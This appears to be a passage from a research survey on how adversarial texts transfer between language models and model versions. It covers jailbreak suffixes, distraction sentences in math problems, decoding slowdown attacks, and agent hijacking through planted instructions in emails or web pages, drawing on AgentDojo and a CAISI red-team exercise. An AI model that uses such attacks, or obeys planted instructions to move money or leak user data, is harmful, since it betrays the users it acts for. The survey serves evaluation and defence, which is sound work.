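The full search starts from a phrase such as "the the the" and attaches it to a batch of examples. Working from left to right, it tests perhaps 20 candidates for each position and keeps the best five or so phrases for the next position. It then repeats this on new batches. Because the loss is an average over many examples, the search tends to find phrases that work on most of them. Wallace and colleagues also tried a version of PGD that takes a small step and then jumps to the nearest token, but it converged more slowly.

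The search can also succeed by changing the correct label of the text. For example, adding "amazing" to a negative film review can make a model call it positive, but the word also makes the review more positive. Wallace and colleagues therefore banned words that express sentiment. Three added words still reduced a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

### From one reading-comprehension model to three others

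SQuAD is a set of questions about paragraphs, in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues picked a wrong answer for each type of question, such as "New York" for "where" and "January 2014" for "when", and searched for words to put around it. They placed the resulting text at the start of every paragraph and counted the attack as successful only when the model returned exactly the planted answer.

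The source model was BiDAF, a fairly simple network. The target models were QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently, one using ELMo embeddings and the other individual characters. Wallace and colleagues then repeated the search on two source models at once, the original BiDAF and a second one trained from a different random start. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for triggers optimised on one source model, then for those optimised on two.

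| Questions | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 → 31.6 | 14.2 → 14.2 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 20.6 → 20.6 |
| Who | 48.3 → 34.4 | 21.9 → 28.9 | 4.2 → 7.3 | 15.4 → 33.5 |
| When | 44.0 → 39.4 | 20.8 → 25.1 | 31.4 → 24.8 | 18.0 → 18.4 |
| Where | 46.7 → 42.9 | 9.4 → 14.4 | 5.9 → 30.7 | 9.4 → 8.4 |

Most triggers lost more than half their effect on a new model, but the "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo version of BiDAF than on the model it was optimised on. Searching with one source model and with two produced the same "why" trigger. For the other three question types, adding the second source model raised the average success rate on the target models from about 15% to 21%, although the rate fell in two of the nine combinations of question type and target model. On the original BiDAF, the average fell from 46% to 39%. The two source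 models had the same architecture and training data, so the second could only help the search avoid the peculiarities of a single training run.

Deleting certain words from a trigger made it stronger on the ELMo version of BiDAF, although deleting any word made it weaker on the original. Such deletions raised the "why" trigger's success rate on the ELMo version from 49.7% to 72.9%. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the triggers had overfitted to the original BiDAF. However, they found the shorter triggers by querying the ELMo model, so the 72.9% is the result of a small new search on the target model, not a transfer rate.

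The triggers seem to work because all these models learned from SQuAD to select a phrase of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, BiDAF returned the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why".

Wallace and colleagues found even simpler triggers for natural language inference. They optimised single words on two models with different architectures and placed them before the hypothesis. One negative word reduced accuracy on entailment items from about 90% to 0.5% or less on both source models and on a third model not used in the search. An unrelated noun also reduced accuracy to below 1%, so the effect is not limited to negative words, which could change the right answer.

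Wallace and colleagues hardly needed the search to find effective triggers for SNLI models. They also picked words solely because they often appear with contradictions in the SNLI training data, and three of these reduced one model's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Triggers like these should transfer to any model trained on SNLI, but may stop working when a developer changes the training data.

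### The dispute over universal suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues adapted the token search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They optimised suffixes (triggers added to the end of a request) on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models. They reported success rates of nearly 90% on GPT-3.5, about 50% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Companies have long since replaced all these models, so the figures are now of historical interest.

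Meade, Patel and Reddy (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024) repeated the search with the same groups of source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. Some suffixes transferred, for example from Vicuna to Guanaco, but many did not. They transferred least well to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the three model families trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The average effect on one model from each of these families was zero.

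The two studies measured success differently. For their highest rates, Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked on it, much as in worst-case error. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, which usually gives a lower figure.

Meade and colleagues also subtracted the rate at which a model responded harmfully without any suffix. Vicuna did so for 8% of requests in one standard collection, so a raw success rate would include harmful responses that the suffix did not cause. They judged whether a response was harmful with a classifier, Llama-Guard, instead of the earlier string-based check, which they call brittle. Such a check looks for set phrases, such as an apology, and can count a reply as harmful just because it contains none of them. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because many of the original ones were about the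 same thing. They tested the suffixes on the requests used in the search, so unfamiliar requests did not cause the poor transfer.

Zou and colleagues' results support the claim that a suffix optimised on open models can work on some commercial ones. Meade and colleagues don't dispute this. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also say that suffixes capable of transferring to preference-optimised models may exist. Their evidence is against the stronger claim that the search reliably finds suffixes that work on most other models. They put little weight on results from commercial models, since a company may have blocked known suffixes or added filters without announcing it.

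The results for preference-optimised models are harder to interpret. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 points on average. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on the 7B and 13B versions had no effect on either. A suffix that fails on the model it was optimised on can't show much about transfer, so the lack of transfer may be partly due to a search that was too weak. It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from preference optimisation, because the six models belong to only three families and differ in other ways. OpenChat, which was not trained with preference optimisation, also resisted the transferred suffixes.

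Models trained only on examples of good responses were easier to attack, and the search for trigger phrases took fewer steps. Ordinary tests did not always show the difference. Meade and colleagues trained one such model to imitate Llama 2, and it responded harmfully to 0.2% of plain requests, compared with 0% for Llama 2.

Since these suffixes so often fail on a different model, an updated model's resistance to an old one is weak evidence of greater robustness.

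### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference v between the two averages. This is the model's *refusal direction*. If a is the model's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the same prompt with a suffix, then

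$$\text{suffix push} = a\cdot v - a'\cdot v$$

If a·v is 5 and a′·v is 2, the suffix has a push of 3, and the model's activation now looks more like its activations on harmless prompts.

Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 prompts on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 prompts, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on prompts they were not optimised for. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, without adjusting for other factors.

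Three other predictors were less consistent. When all the activation measures were analysed together, prompts whose activations lay further along the refusal direction were significantly harder to attack in three of the four models. Movement at right angles to that direction made attacks succeed more often in two models and less often in the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so an evaluator can't tell from the wording alone which prompts a suffix will work on.

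The results above are for new prompts on the same model. The evidence on transfer between models comes from a single pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen, push again predicted success, and each one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 3.8. Very few suffixes worked when moved from Qwen to Llama, and no predictor was statistically significant in that direction.

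Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more strongly aligned model to a less aligned one, but with only one pair of models we can't separate the effect of alignment from the effects of size, architecture or training data. If the pattern holds more widely, suffixes optimised on an older and weaker model will tend to miss the failures of a better-trained successor.

Push is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Measuring push on an updated model requires access to that model's activations, and an evaluator with that access can test the suffix directly.

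### Irrelevant sentences and misleading hints in mathematics problems

Failures are much easier to identify in mathematics problems, because adding an irrelevant sentence at the end doesn't change the correct answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for such sentences using DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, and then tried them on stronger reasoning models. One sentence was about how much cats sleep.

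The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed sentences, DeepSeek V3 attempted the problems, and another model judged the answers. The search used no gradients. The most effective sentences were then tried on models such as DeepSeek R1, where a single sentence could triple the error rate. Searching on the cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money, and enough of the failures transferred here to make that worthwhile. The absolute increase depends on the starting error rate, since tripling could mean a rise from 2% to 6% or from 20% to 60%.

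A search can also train a model to write a new distraction for each problem. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to write misleading hints for them. For a problem q and a hint h, the reward for the hint is the resulting fall in the model's success rate p:

$$\text{reward} = p(q) - p(q,h)$$

If the model solves a problem 80% of the time without the hint and 30% with it, the reward for the hint is 0.5. If the model solves the problem only 10% of the time without a hint, the reward can't exceed 0.1. Training therefore favours hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve, and the model has to find new hints as it learns to resist the old ones.

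Hints from a 4-billion-parameter version reduced the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 percentage points. The effect is modest, but the source model was very small by comparison. With this method, the evaluator would freeze the hint-writing model instead of a phrase, and could use it to write new instances for problems no developer has seen.

### Changing the task but not the model

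Jev is a commercial "typed decision model". A developer gives it a question with fixed answer options, and it returns a probability for each option without writing any text. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether a suffix optimised for one question also works on others. The source and target models are the same, so this isn't transfer between models, but it shows how much a trigger depends on the task.

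Liu and colleagues had no access to Jev's weights. Their search makes small edits to a suffix, queries Jev on ten documents with the suffix attached, and keeps the versions that most increase the average probability of the wrong answer. They banned words connected with the subject of the question so that the suffix would not change the right answer. They left film reviews out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment even with this ban. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the search retests each apparent success three times before accepting it.

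On nine datasets, such as news stories, patents and court decisions, a suffix optimised for each dataset changed Jev's answer on 114 of 264 new documents (43%). A neutral note changed none. When each suffix was tried on the other eight datasets, each with its own question, it changed 18% of answers on average over the 72 combinations. One suffix, optimised on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets and 45% on a sixth. Those six combinations account for about two fifths of the changed answers in the 72 combinations, and the average for the remaining 66 is about 12%.

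Liu and colleagues first tried common prompt injections, fixed instructions hidden in the document that Jev has to judge. None of these changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests, so using only fixed texts would have led to a very different conclusion.

Even a separate search on each document could miss failures. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries, searching with 2,000 queries per document found failures on only 5% of the documents tested, but the suffix optimised on ten training documents caused failures on 63% of another sample from the same pool.

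### Changing one of two models in a system

*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) optimised suffixes against speculative decoding, in which a small model called the drafter predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping the ones it accepts. The more tokens the main model accepts, the faster the system runs. The paper used a gradient-guided search to find suffixes that make the main model reject more of the drafter's tokens, and measured the average number of tokens produced per check.

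Jones and colleagues optimised two kinds of suffix. Speedbump-P lowers the probability that the main model gives to the drafted tokens, and Speedbump-D reduces the overlap between the two models' predictions. Most of the suffixes worked by changing what the main model wrote. When they penalised such changes during the search on mathematics problems, most configurations lost between 66% and 95% of the slowdown. The exception was Speedbump-D with a separate drafter that itself reads the suffix, where the suffix could work by changing the drafter's guesses.

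The difference determined whether each suffix still worked after a given replacement. Jones and colleagues took Speedbump-P suffixes optimised with one drafter and tried them on six other drafting methods with the same main model. On mathematics problems, these suffixes reduced output by an average of 1.20 tokens per check, compared with 0.73 for suffixes optimised for those methods. When Jones and colleagues instead switched the main model between the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, the Speedbump-P suffixes kept only 12% to 43% of the effect of newly optimised ones.

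Speedbump-D showed the reverse pattern. On mathematics problems and news summaries, its suffixes had almost no effect when used with a different drafting method. With the same separate drafter but a different main model, they were still almost as effective as new suffixes, and in three of six cases they worked better.

Jones and colleagues also tested the suffixes on a set of programming problems, where optimisation made much less difference. Random suffixes changed the result by up to 0.31 tokens per check, and optimised ones changed it by between 0.34 and 0.38 on average. Without the random suffixes for comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken the effect of adding almost any text for a failure found by the search.

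A suffix kept working when the part of the system it exploited stayed the same, as with the shared image encoders described earlier. Replacing the drafter and replacing the main model have opposite effects on the two kinds of suffix, so an evaluator who knows only that "the model" has changed can't predict whether an old suffix will still work.

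## The same adversarial texts run on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

Developers often update commercial language models, and outside evaluators seldom know what has changed. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adversarial texts work as well on a new version of a model as on the old one. The revised study covers 33 models: ten versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirteen of Meta's Llama (generations 1 to 3) and ten of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 to 3). Llama and Qwen are each covered in three sizes. Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not consistently improve robustness.

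### Two frozen tests and one fresh search

The misclassification test gives the model a sorting task, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The prompt contains an instruction and a question, sometimes with three worked examples, and Liu and colleagues altered these parts separately and together. The altered instructions came from the PromptBench collection, whose source models include T5 and UL2, two older language models. One of these instructions ends with a string of ten random characters. The altered questions came from AdvGLUE, a collection aimed at small, earlier-generation language models. One of its film reviews has "jovial" in place of "happy". AdvGLUE also includes some items from Adversarial NLI.

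In the hallucination test, the model chooses between a true and a false version of an answer to a question, a reply in a conversation, or a summary of a news article. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote three false versions for each of 5,000 items, and Liu and colleagues kept the one least similar to the true version, with help from human annotators. They did not select for how well the false versions misled a model, so the test, though frozen, is only loosely adversarial.

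The refusal test, by contrast, is re-optimised for every version. Three automated searches, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, reword harmful requests and use the target model's replies to guide the next attempt. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply provides what was requested.

### Scores by version

The table gives results for the GPT models in per cent. The first two columns come from the film-review task, without worked examples. The accuracy lost is (C − R)/C, where C is a model's accuracy on unaltered prompts and R is its accuracy on altered ones. The last two columns are averages over the three searches and over the three kinds of true-or-false item.

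| Version | Accuracy lost, altered instruction | Accuracy lost, altered review | Plain requests refused | Refused under search | True answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 36.7 | 38.5 | 71.3 | 22.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 79.4 | 45.0 | 100.0 | 43.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 97.5 | 25.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.4 | 28.6 | 53.7 | 44.4 | 73.8 |
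| GPT-4, November 2023 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 91.2 | 52.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 2.6 | 26.0 | 85.0 | 66.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 20.1 | 46.2 | 69.4 | 49.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6.3 | 29.7 | 53.7 | 17.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 6.5 | 28.8 | 68.1 | 31.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 6.8 | 31.8 | 71.9 | 37.5 | 72.5 |

The GPT-3.5 release of November 2023 refused the most harmful requests of the three GPT-3.5 versions and did worst on the other two tests, though it was not the worst at choosing between summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures harmed its other abilities. This is a guess about the model, because the OpenAI announcement they cite introduced "GPTs", customisable versions of ChatGPT. To support it, they trained Qwen2 7B further on about 20,000 safety examples. Under PAIR, the share of requests it refused rose from 16.9% to 86.3%,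 while its accuracy on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. The experiment shows that such a trade-off can occur, but one training run on one small model can't show that it happened at OpenAI.

Much of the November release's poor classification score has little to do with adversarial texts. It got only 18.9% of the unaltered film reviews right, when guessing would get about half. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often did not follow the required answer format. Llama had a related problem on another task, where its answers often had the right meaning but did not match the five-token label "not_entailment".

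The scores on RTE, a small natural language inference task, are almost useless for measuring robustness. With worked examples in the prompt, the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and all four versions of GPT-4 each lost 0.0% of their accuracy to altered instructions and 19.7% to altered questions. Six models are very unlikely to fail at identical rates. The figures look as if they came from a model that gives every item the same label. If that label were correct for 55% of the unaltered questions and 44% of the altered ones, the model would lose 20% of its accuracy even though the alterations hadn't misled it. A model that always gave the other label would go from 45% to 56%, a gain of 24%, and all three sizes of the original Llama gained 24.6%. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this pattern.

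The results for GPT-4 on film reviews are more informative. Until April 2024, altered instructions hardly affected it, but altered reviews reduced its accuracy by more than a quarter. Alterations found on T5 and similar models therefore transferred to GPT-4 when they were in the review but not when they were in the instructions. When Liu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5's loss from altered instructions fell from 36.7% to 0.9%. A developer could get that improvement on a frozen test by changing only the prompt.

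These results don't show how hard it would be to find new instructions or reviews that mislead GPT-4. An evaluator would have to repeat the search on each version to find out, as others have since done with Claude releases. Liu and colleagues used existing texts because querying the GPT models for several weeks was expensive.

### Plain requests and searched ones

The refusal test does include a fresh search. Its results for Qwen show what a fixed set of requests can miss. The table gives the percentage of requests that each generation of the smallest model refused.

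| Version | Plain requests | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | 25.0 | 11.9 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 31.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 40.0 | 21.3 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 90.6 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

An evaluator who ran only the plain requests would have seen refusals more than triple, but refusals under adversarial search barely changed. For the 72B model, refusals of plain requests rose from 21.9% to 91.9% between Qwen 1.5 and 2.5, while refusals under PAIR fell from 34.8% to 14.9%.

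The 34.8% is also partly due to a weakness in the search. Qwen 1.5 refused fewer plain requests than reworded ones, so PAIR often failed on requests that needed no rewording. The same happened with TAP on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which refused 53.7% of plain requests and 62.5% of reworded ones. An evaluator should also try the original request and count the model as having failed if either version succeeds. Otherwise, some of the apparent robustness comes from an unsuccessful search. Developers may also have trained their models against these searches, which were well known by 2024. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI probably did so for GPT-4o.

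The word "refused" is misleading for Llama. Meta had not trained the original Llama to refuse anything, yet every size of it was counted as refusing more than 96% of plain requests. The untuned Llama 2 7B also had a higher refusal rate than the chat version under all three searches. The most likely reason is that an untuned model often rambles instead of answering, and GPT-4, as judge, counts any reply without the requested information as a refusal. Results for the tuned versions alone are mixed. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the large model's refusal rate rose from 42.5% to 50.0% under PAIR but fell from 56.9% to 46.9% under TAP.

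The true-or-false test can't separate these families. Every Llama and Qwen model except the smaller tuned Llama 3 scored between 42% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Regressions inside an average

GPT-4o's average on the true-or-false test fell from 76.2% to 72.5% between August and November 2024. The later version did better on questions and conversations, but its score on summaries dropped from 81.1% to 60.2%. Averages over individual items can hide changes in the same way. If an update raises the number of correct answers from 700 to 720 out of 1,000, it may have fixed 20 items and broken none, or fixed 80 and broken 60. The number of broken items could be anywhere from 0 to 280, since the old model could have got right all 280 items that the new one gets wrong.

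A *negative flip* is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input for which a search finds a successful alteration on the new model but not on the old one. The search runs separately on each model, so the measure doesn't depend on whether attacks transfer between them. Some of these flips may be weaknesses that the old model already had but the search missed.

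Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench and treated every possible replacement of one by another as an update. They attacked 2,000 test images with Auto-PGD, using the DLR objective and 50 steps. Even when the new model was more robust on average, it misclassified some attacked images that the old model had classified correctly, roughly 2% to 6% of the test set. In one such update, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images. The new model correctly classified 144 attacked images that the old one had misclassified, but it misclassified 126 of the images that the old one had classified correctly under attack, more than a tenth of them.

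A frozen set of only the old model's failures cannot reveal any of those 126, because the old model scores zero on it and the new one cannot score lower. To find regressions, an evaluator must also keep the inputs that the old model passed, including the starting points of unsuccessful searches, and search from them again. Liu and colleagues could observe versions getting worse because their texts were fitted to other models, so the earlier GPT versions had passed many of them.

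Language models add noise to this count. If a model answers each item correctly with 95% probability and the runs are independent, two runs of the same version will produce negative flips on 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of items. That is as large as most of the effects in the image study. Liu and colleagues sampled Llama's and Qwen's answers partly at random, so comparing single runs would have shown many flips even without an update. An evaluator can measure this background rate by running the old version twice.

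### Training a new version not to regress

An earlier method by Yan and colleagues, positive-congruent training, penalises the new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right. For an input x with correct answer y, it minimises

$$L(y, f(x)) + \lambda\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } x)\big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

L is the usual training loss, and f(x) and f_old(x) are the new and old models' scores for all the classes. α sets how closely the new model matches the old one on all examples, β adds weight to the examples the old model got right, and λ scales the whole penalty.

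This method works for ordinary accuracy but can greatly increase errors under attack. Angioni and colleagues applied it to the ten updates with the most robustness flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. Compared with installing the new model alone, it reduced ordinary negative flips by an average of 1.58 percentage points but increased robustness flips by 11.05. In the worst case, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, so testing only those images would have missed the rise in the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%.

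Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new, more robust model and trains it on adversarial examples. It keeps the model close to its starting point on all of them, and close to the old model on those the old model classifies correctly. On average, this reduced ordinary negative flips by one percentage point but robustness flips by only 0.18 points, from 4.93% to 4.75%. That is fewer than four of 2,000 images per update, and robustness flips increased in three of the ten cases. The figures give little reason to think the method reduces robustness flips at all, though it avoids the damage done by the earlier method. Angioni and colleagues say it only mitigates the problem.

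### Versions built so that old attacks fail

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose image classifier has leaked. An attacker can use the leaked version's gradients to create adversarial images, so the company wants to replace the model with one on which those images don't work, without collecting new training data.

They first explain the idea with linear classifiers in two dimensions. Let A₁ be the region of inputs that version 1 wrongly accepts as the attacker's chosen class, and A₂ the same region for version 2. Transfer from the first to the second is

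$$\frac{\text{area}(A_1 \cap A_2)}{\text{area}(A_1)}$$

If the two boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross in the right place, the regions don't overlap and transfer is zero. But A₂ still exists, and an attacker who searched version 2 directly would find it. The update from weights (2, −1) to (−1, 2) in the opening example was of this kind.

For deep networks, Ding and colleagues add artificial images to the training data of each class they want to protect. They choose these images so that an ordinary classifier's internal features for them lie close to a single point, away from the features of the real images. Each version uses a different point. To pick the next version, they train 50 candidates, attack each with adversarial images made on all the earlier versions, and choose the one that resists best. The versions are about as accurate as the original classifier, at 91.4% on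 CIFAR-10 compared with 92.1%.

In sequences of eight versions, images optimised on one version fooled another version 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on pictures of skin lesions and 2% on faces. The source version misclassified all of them, because Ding and colleagues used only successful attacks. They obtained 1,000 such images from each source version using ordinary attacks such as PGD. They don't report testing the newest version with a fresh attack, but one would probably succeed, since the method doesn't try to stop direct attacks and each version in turn served as a source.

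A developer can therefore raise the score on a frozen set from 0% to about 81% with a new version that is no harder to attack directly. Finding such a version doesn't take much searching. When Ding and colleagues picked one CIFAR-10 candidate whose attacks transferred poorly, fewer than 20% of those attacks succeeded against each of 25 of the other 49 candidates. Nothing suggests that language-model developers do this deliberately, and Ding and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

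Instances optimised on several old versions at once are much more likely to fool a later one. Images made on the first seven CIFAR-10 versions together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. This agrees with the work on photographs and trigger phrases, where using multiple source models also improved transfer. An evaluator who has kept the weights of several earlier releases could optimise instances on them in the same way. When Ding and colleagues added a filter that recognises and blocks inputs made on earlier versions, the success rate fell to 22.5%. A system with such a filter can pass an old test by recognising its instances.

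### Which version did the evaluator test?

All of these comparisons require the evaluator to know which model answered. *Position* argues that this is often impossible with commercial models. Researchers used to know a model's architecture and training data, and could run the same model again. Now many of the most influential models are available only through an interface, and their developers change them without notice, sometimes to block a newly published attack. The evaluator is also testing a whole system, which may include filters on the user's text and the model's answer. If an attack stops working, an outsider can't tell whether the model, a filter or some other component has changed. Two research groups may also compare their results without realising that they tested different systems.

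For example, developers could request GPT-3.5 by the undated name "gpt-3.5-turbo". On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched that name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. Someone who measured how often the model refused plain requests might have reported 71.3% before that day and 97.5% after it, for what looked like the same model.

Testing only dated versions, as Liu and colleagues did for most of their comparisons, establishes which model the developer says it is running, but not whether the filters around the model have changed. Once the developer withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or run a new search for adversarial texts on it. An evaluator who wants to compare a future release with the current model therefore has to save the current model's answers, and run any searches on it, while it is still available.

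Because Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 have open weights, anyone with a copy can return to exactly the same model years later and test it with an attack that didn't exist when it came out. The evaluator still has to record the prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring rule, as the trouble with Llama's labels shows. But results on open models can't replace tests of a closed commercial system, because attacks may not transfer between them.

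A frozen test is most useful for detecting that a model has changed. From 22 January 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the misclassification test every week on the default versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between 12 and 19 February, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered questions fell on three of the five tasks and rose on a fourth, and its accuracy on altered questions also changed. The release notes confirmed that the default version of GPT-3.5 had been switched. GPT-4's default remained the June 2023 version, and its accuracy hardly changed over the same weeks, so ordinary variation in the test was probably too small to explain the changes in GPT-3.5's results.

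## The agent hijacking test rebuilt for an upgraded Claude model

*Robustness Over Time* used new versions of GPT to classify old adversarial texts because searching for new ones on every version would have cost too much. In January 2025, a US government institute published the results of such a search on one new release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best older attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack written for the new model succeeded 81% of the time.

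Both sets of attacks were attempts to hijack an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, for instance to read email, book a hotel or run a program. The agent receives the user's request and everything else it reads as one body of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in text the agent will read, such as an email to the user or a web page. Researchers call this *agent hijacking* or indirect prompt injection. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Refusing the task is not a good result either, because the user has asked for nothing harmful.

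### User tasks, planted instructions and scoring in AgentDojo

The institute used the test from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each test case pairs a *user task*, such as paying a bill, with an *injection task*, the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The evaluator plants instructions for the injection task somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it requires, so the evaluator can pick a place that the agent will read.

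Every user task in an environment meets every injection task in the same environment. In the order given above, the number of cases is

$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the environment and counts the attack as a success if the attacker's goal was met, for example if the money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. A second program checks whether the agent did what the user asked.

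The second check matters because a model can resist hijacking through incompetence. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often tried to follow the planted instruction but couldn't carry it out. One injection task in the travel environment required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. This attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which often completed only one of the two steps. An update that makes a model worse at using tools can therefore lower the attack success rate.

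The wording of a planted text can also make it specific to one model. Debenedetti and colleagues' most effective message addressed the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with both names right, 45.8% with neutral wording, and 23.7% when it called the model Claude. An evaluator who reused messages addressed to one model on a successor with another name might see half the successes disappear, even if the two models were equally easy to hijack.

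AgentDojo's creators built it as a framework to which other people could add attacks and tasks. They did so because the available prompt injections were generic texts not tailored to the model, whereas image classifiers already had AutoAttack, which runs a new search against each model. AgentDojo has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks. Two success rates "on AgentDojo" may therefore come from different cases as well as different attacks.

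### A fresh search on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judged only on AgentDojo's existing attacks, this version was much more robust than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and among the best models tested.

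CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to organise a red-teaming exercise, in which people play the attacker. As in Adversarial NLI, people searched for the attacks, without gradients or any automated procedure. They developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks from the workspace environment, and CAISI measured how often these attacks succeeded on the workspace tasks it had held back, which gave the 81% figure.

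The held-back tasks rule out the explanation that attacks succeeded more often because the red team had tuned them to the particular emails and calendar entries in the test. Attacks tuned that way should have done worse on unfamiliar tasks. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, although nobody had designed them for those. Unlike most of the suffixes optimised against Jev, they evidently exploited something about the model that did not depend much on the task.

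The 11% and the 81% both describe the upgraded model, so the difference between them measures how much the old attacks missed. It doesn't show whether the upgrade made Claude harder to hijack. Testing that would have required the red team to spend the same effort on the earlier Sonnet, and CAISI reports no such test. Attacks on the earlier version might have reached 81% with less work, or 95% with the same work, in which case the upgrade would still be an improvement. CAISI also doesn't say how many people took part in the red teaming or for how long, so a later evaluator who got 40% on another Claude release couldn't tell whether the model was better or the red team had worked less.

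CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard cases and added injection tasks for more serious harms: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these new tasks, which a frozen test set would not have included.

### One try and twenty-five tries

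AgentDojo normally runs each attack once, but a language model's output varies from run to run, and an attacker can usually send several emails. CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five injection tasks and counted it as a success if any try worked. The average success rate across the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

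$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of working at least once in 25 tries. For an attack that works 57% of the time, the chance of failing all 25 tries is less than one in a billion. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, CAISI would have measured almost 100% after 25 tries instead of 80%, so the success rates must have differed greatly from task to task. For example, hypothetical rates of 95%, 95%, 88%, 6% and 1% for the five tasks average 57% on a single try and 80% after 25. Extra tries would add little to the first three rates but would raise the fourth from 6% to 79%.

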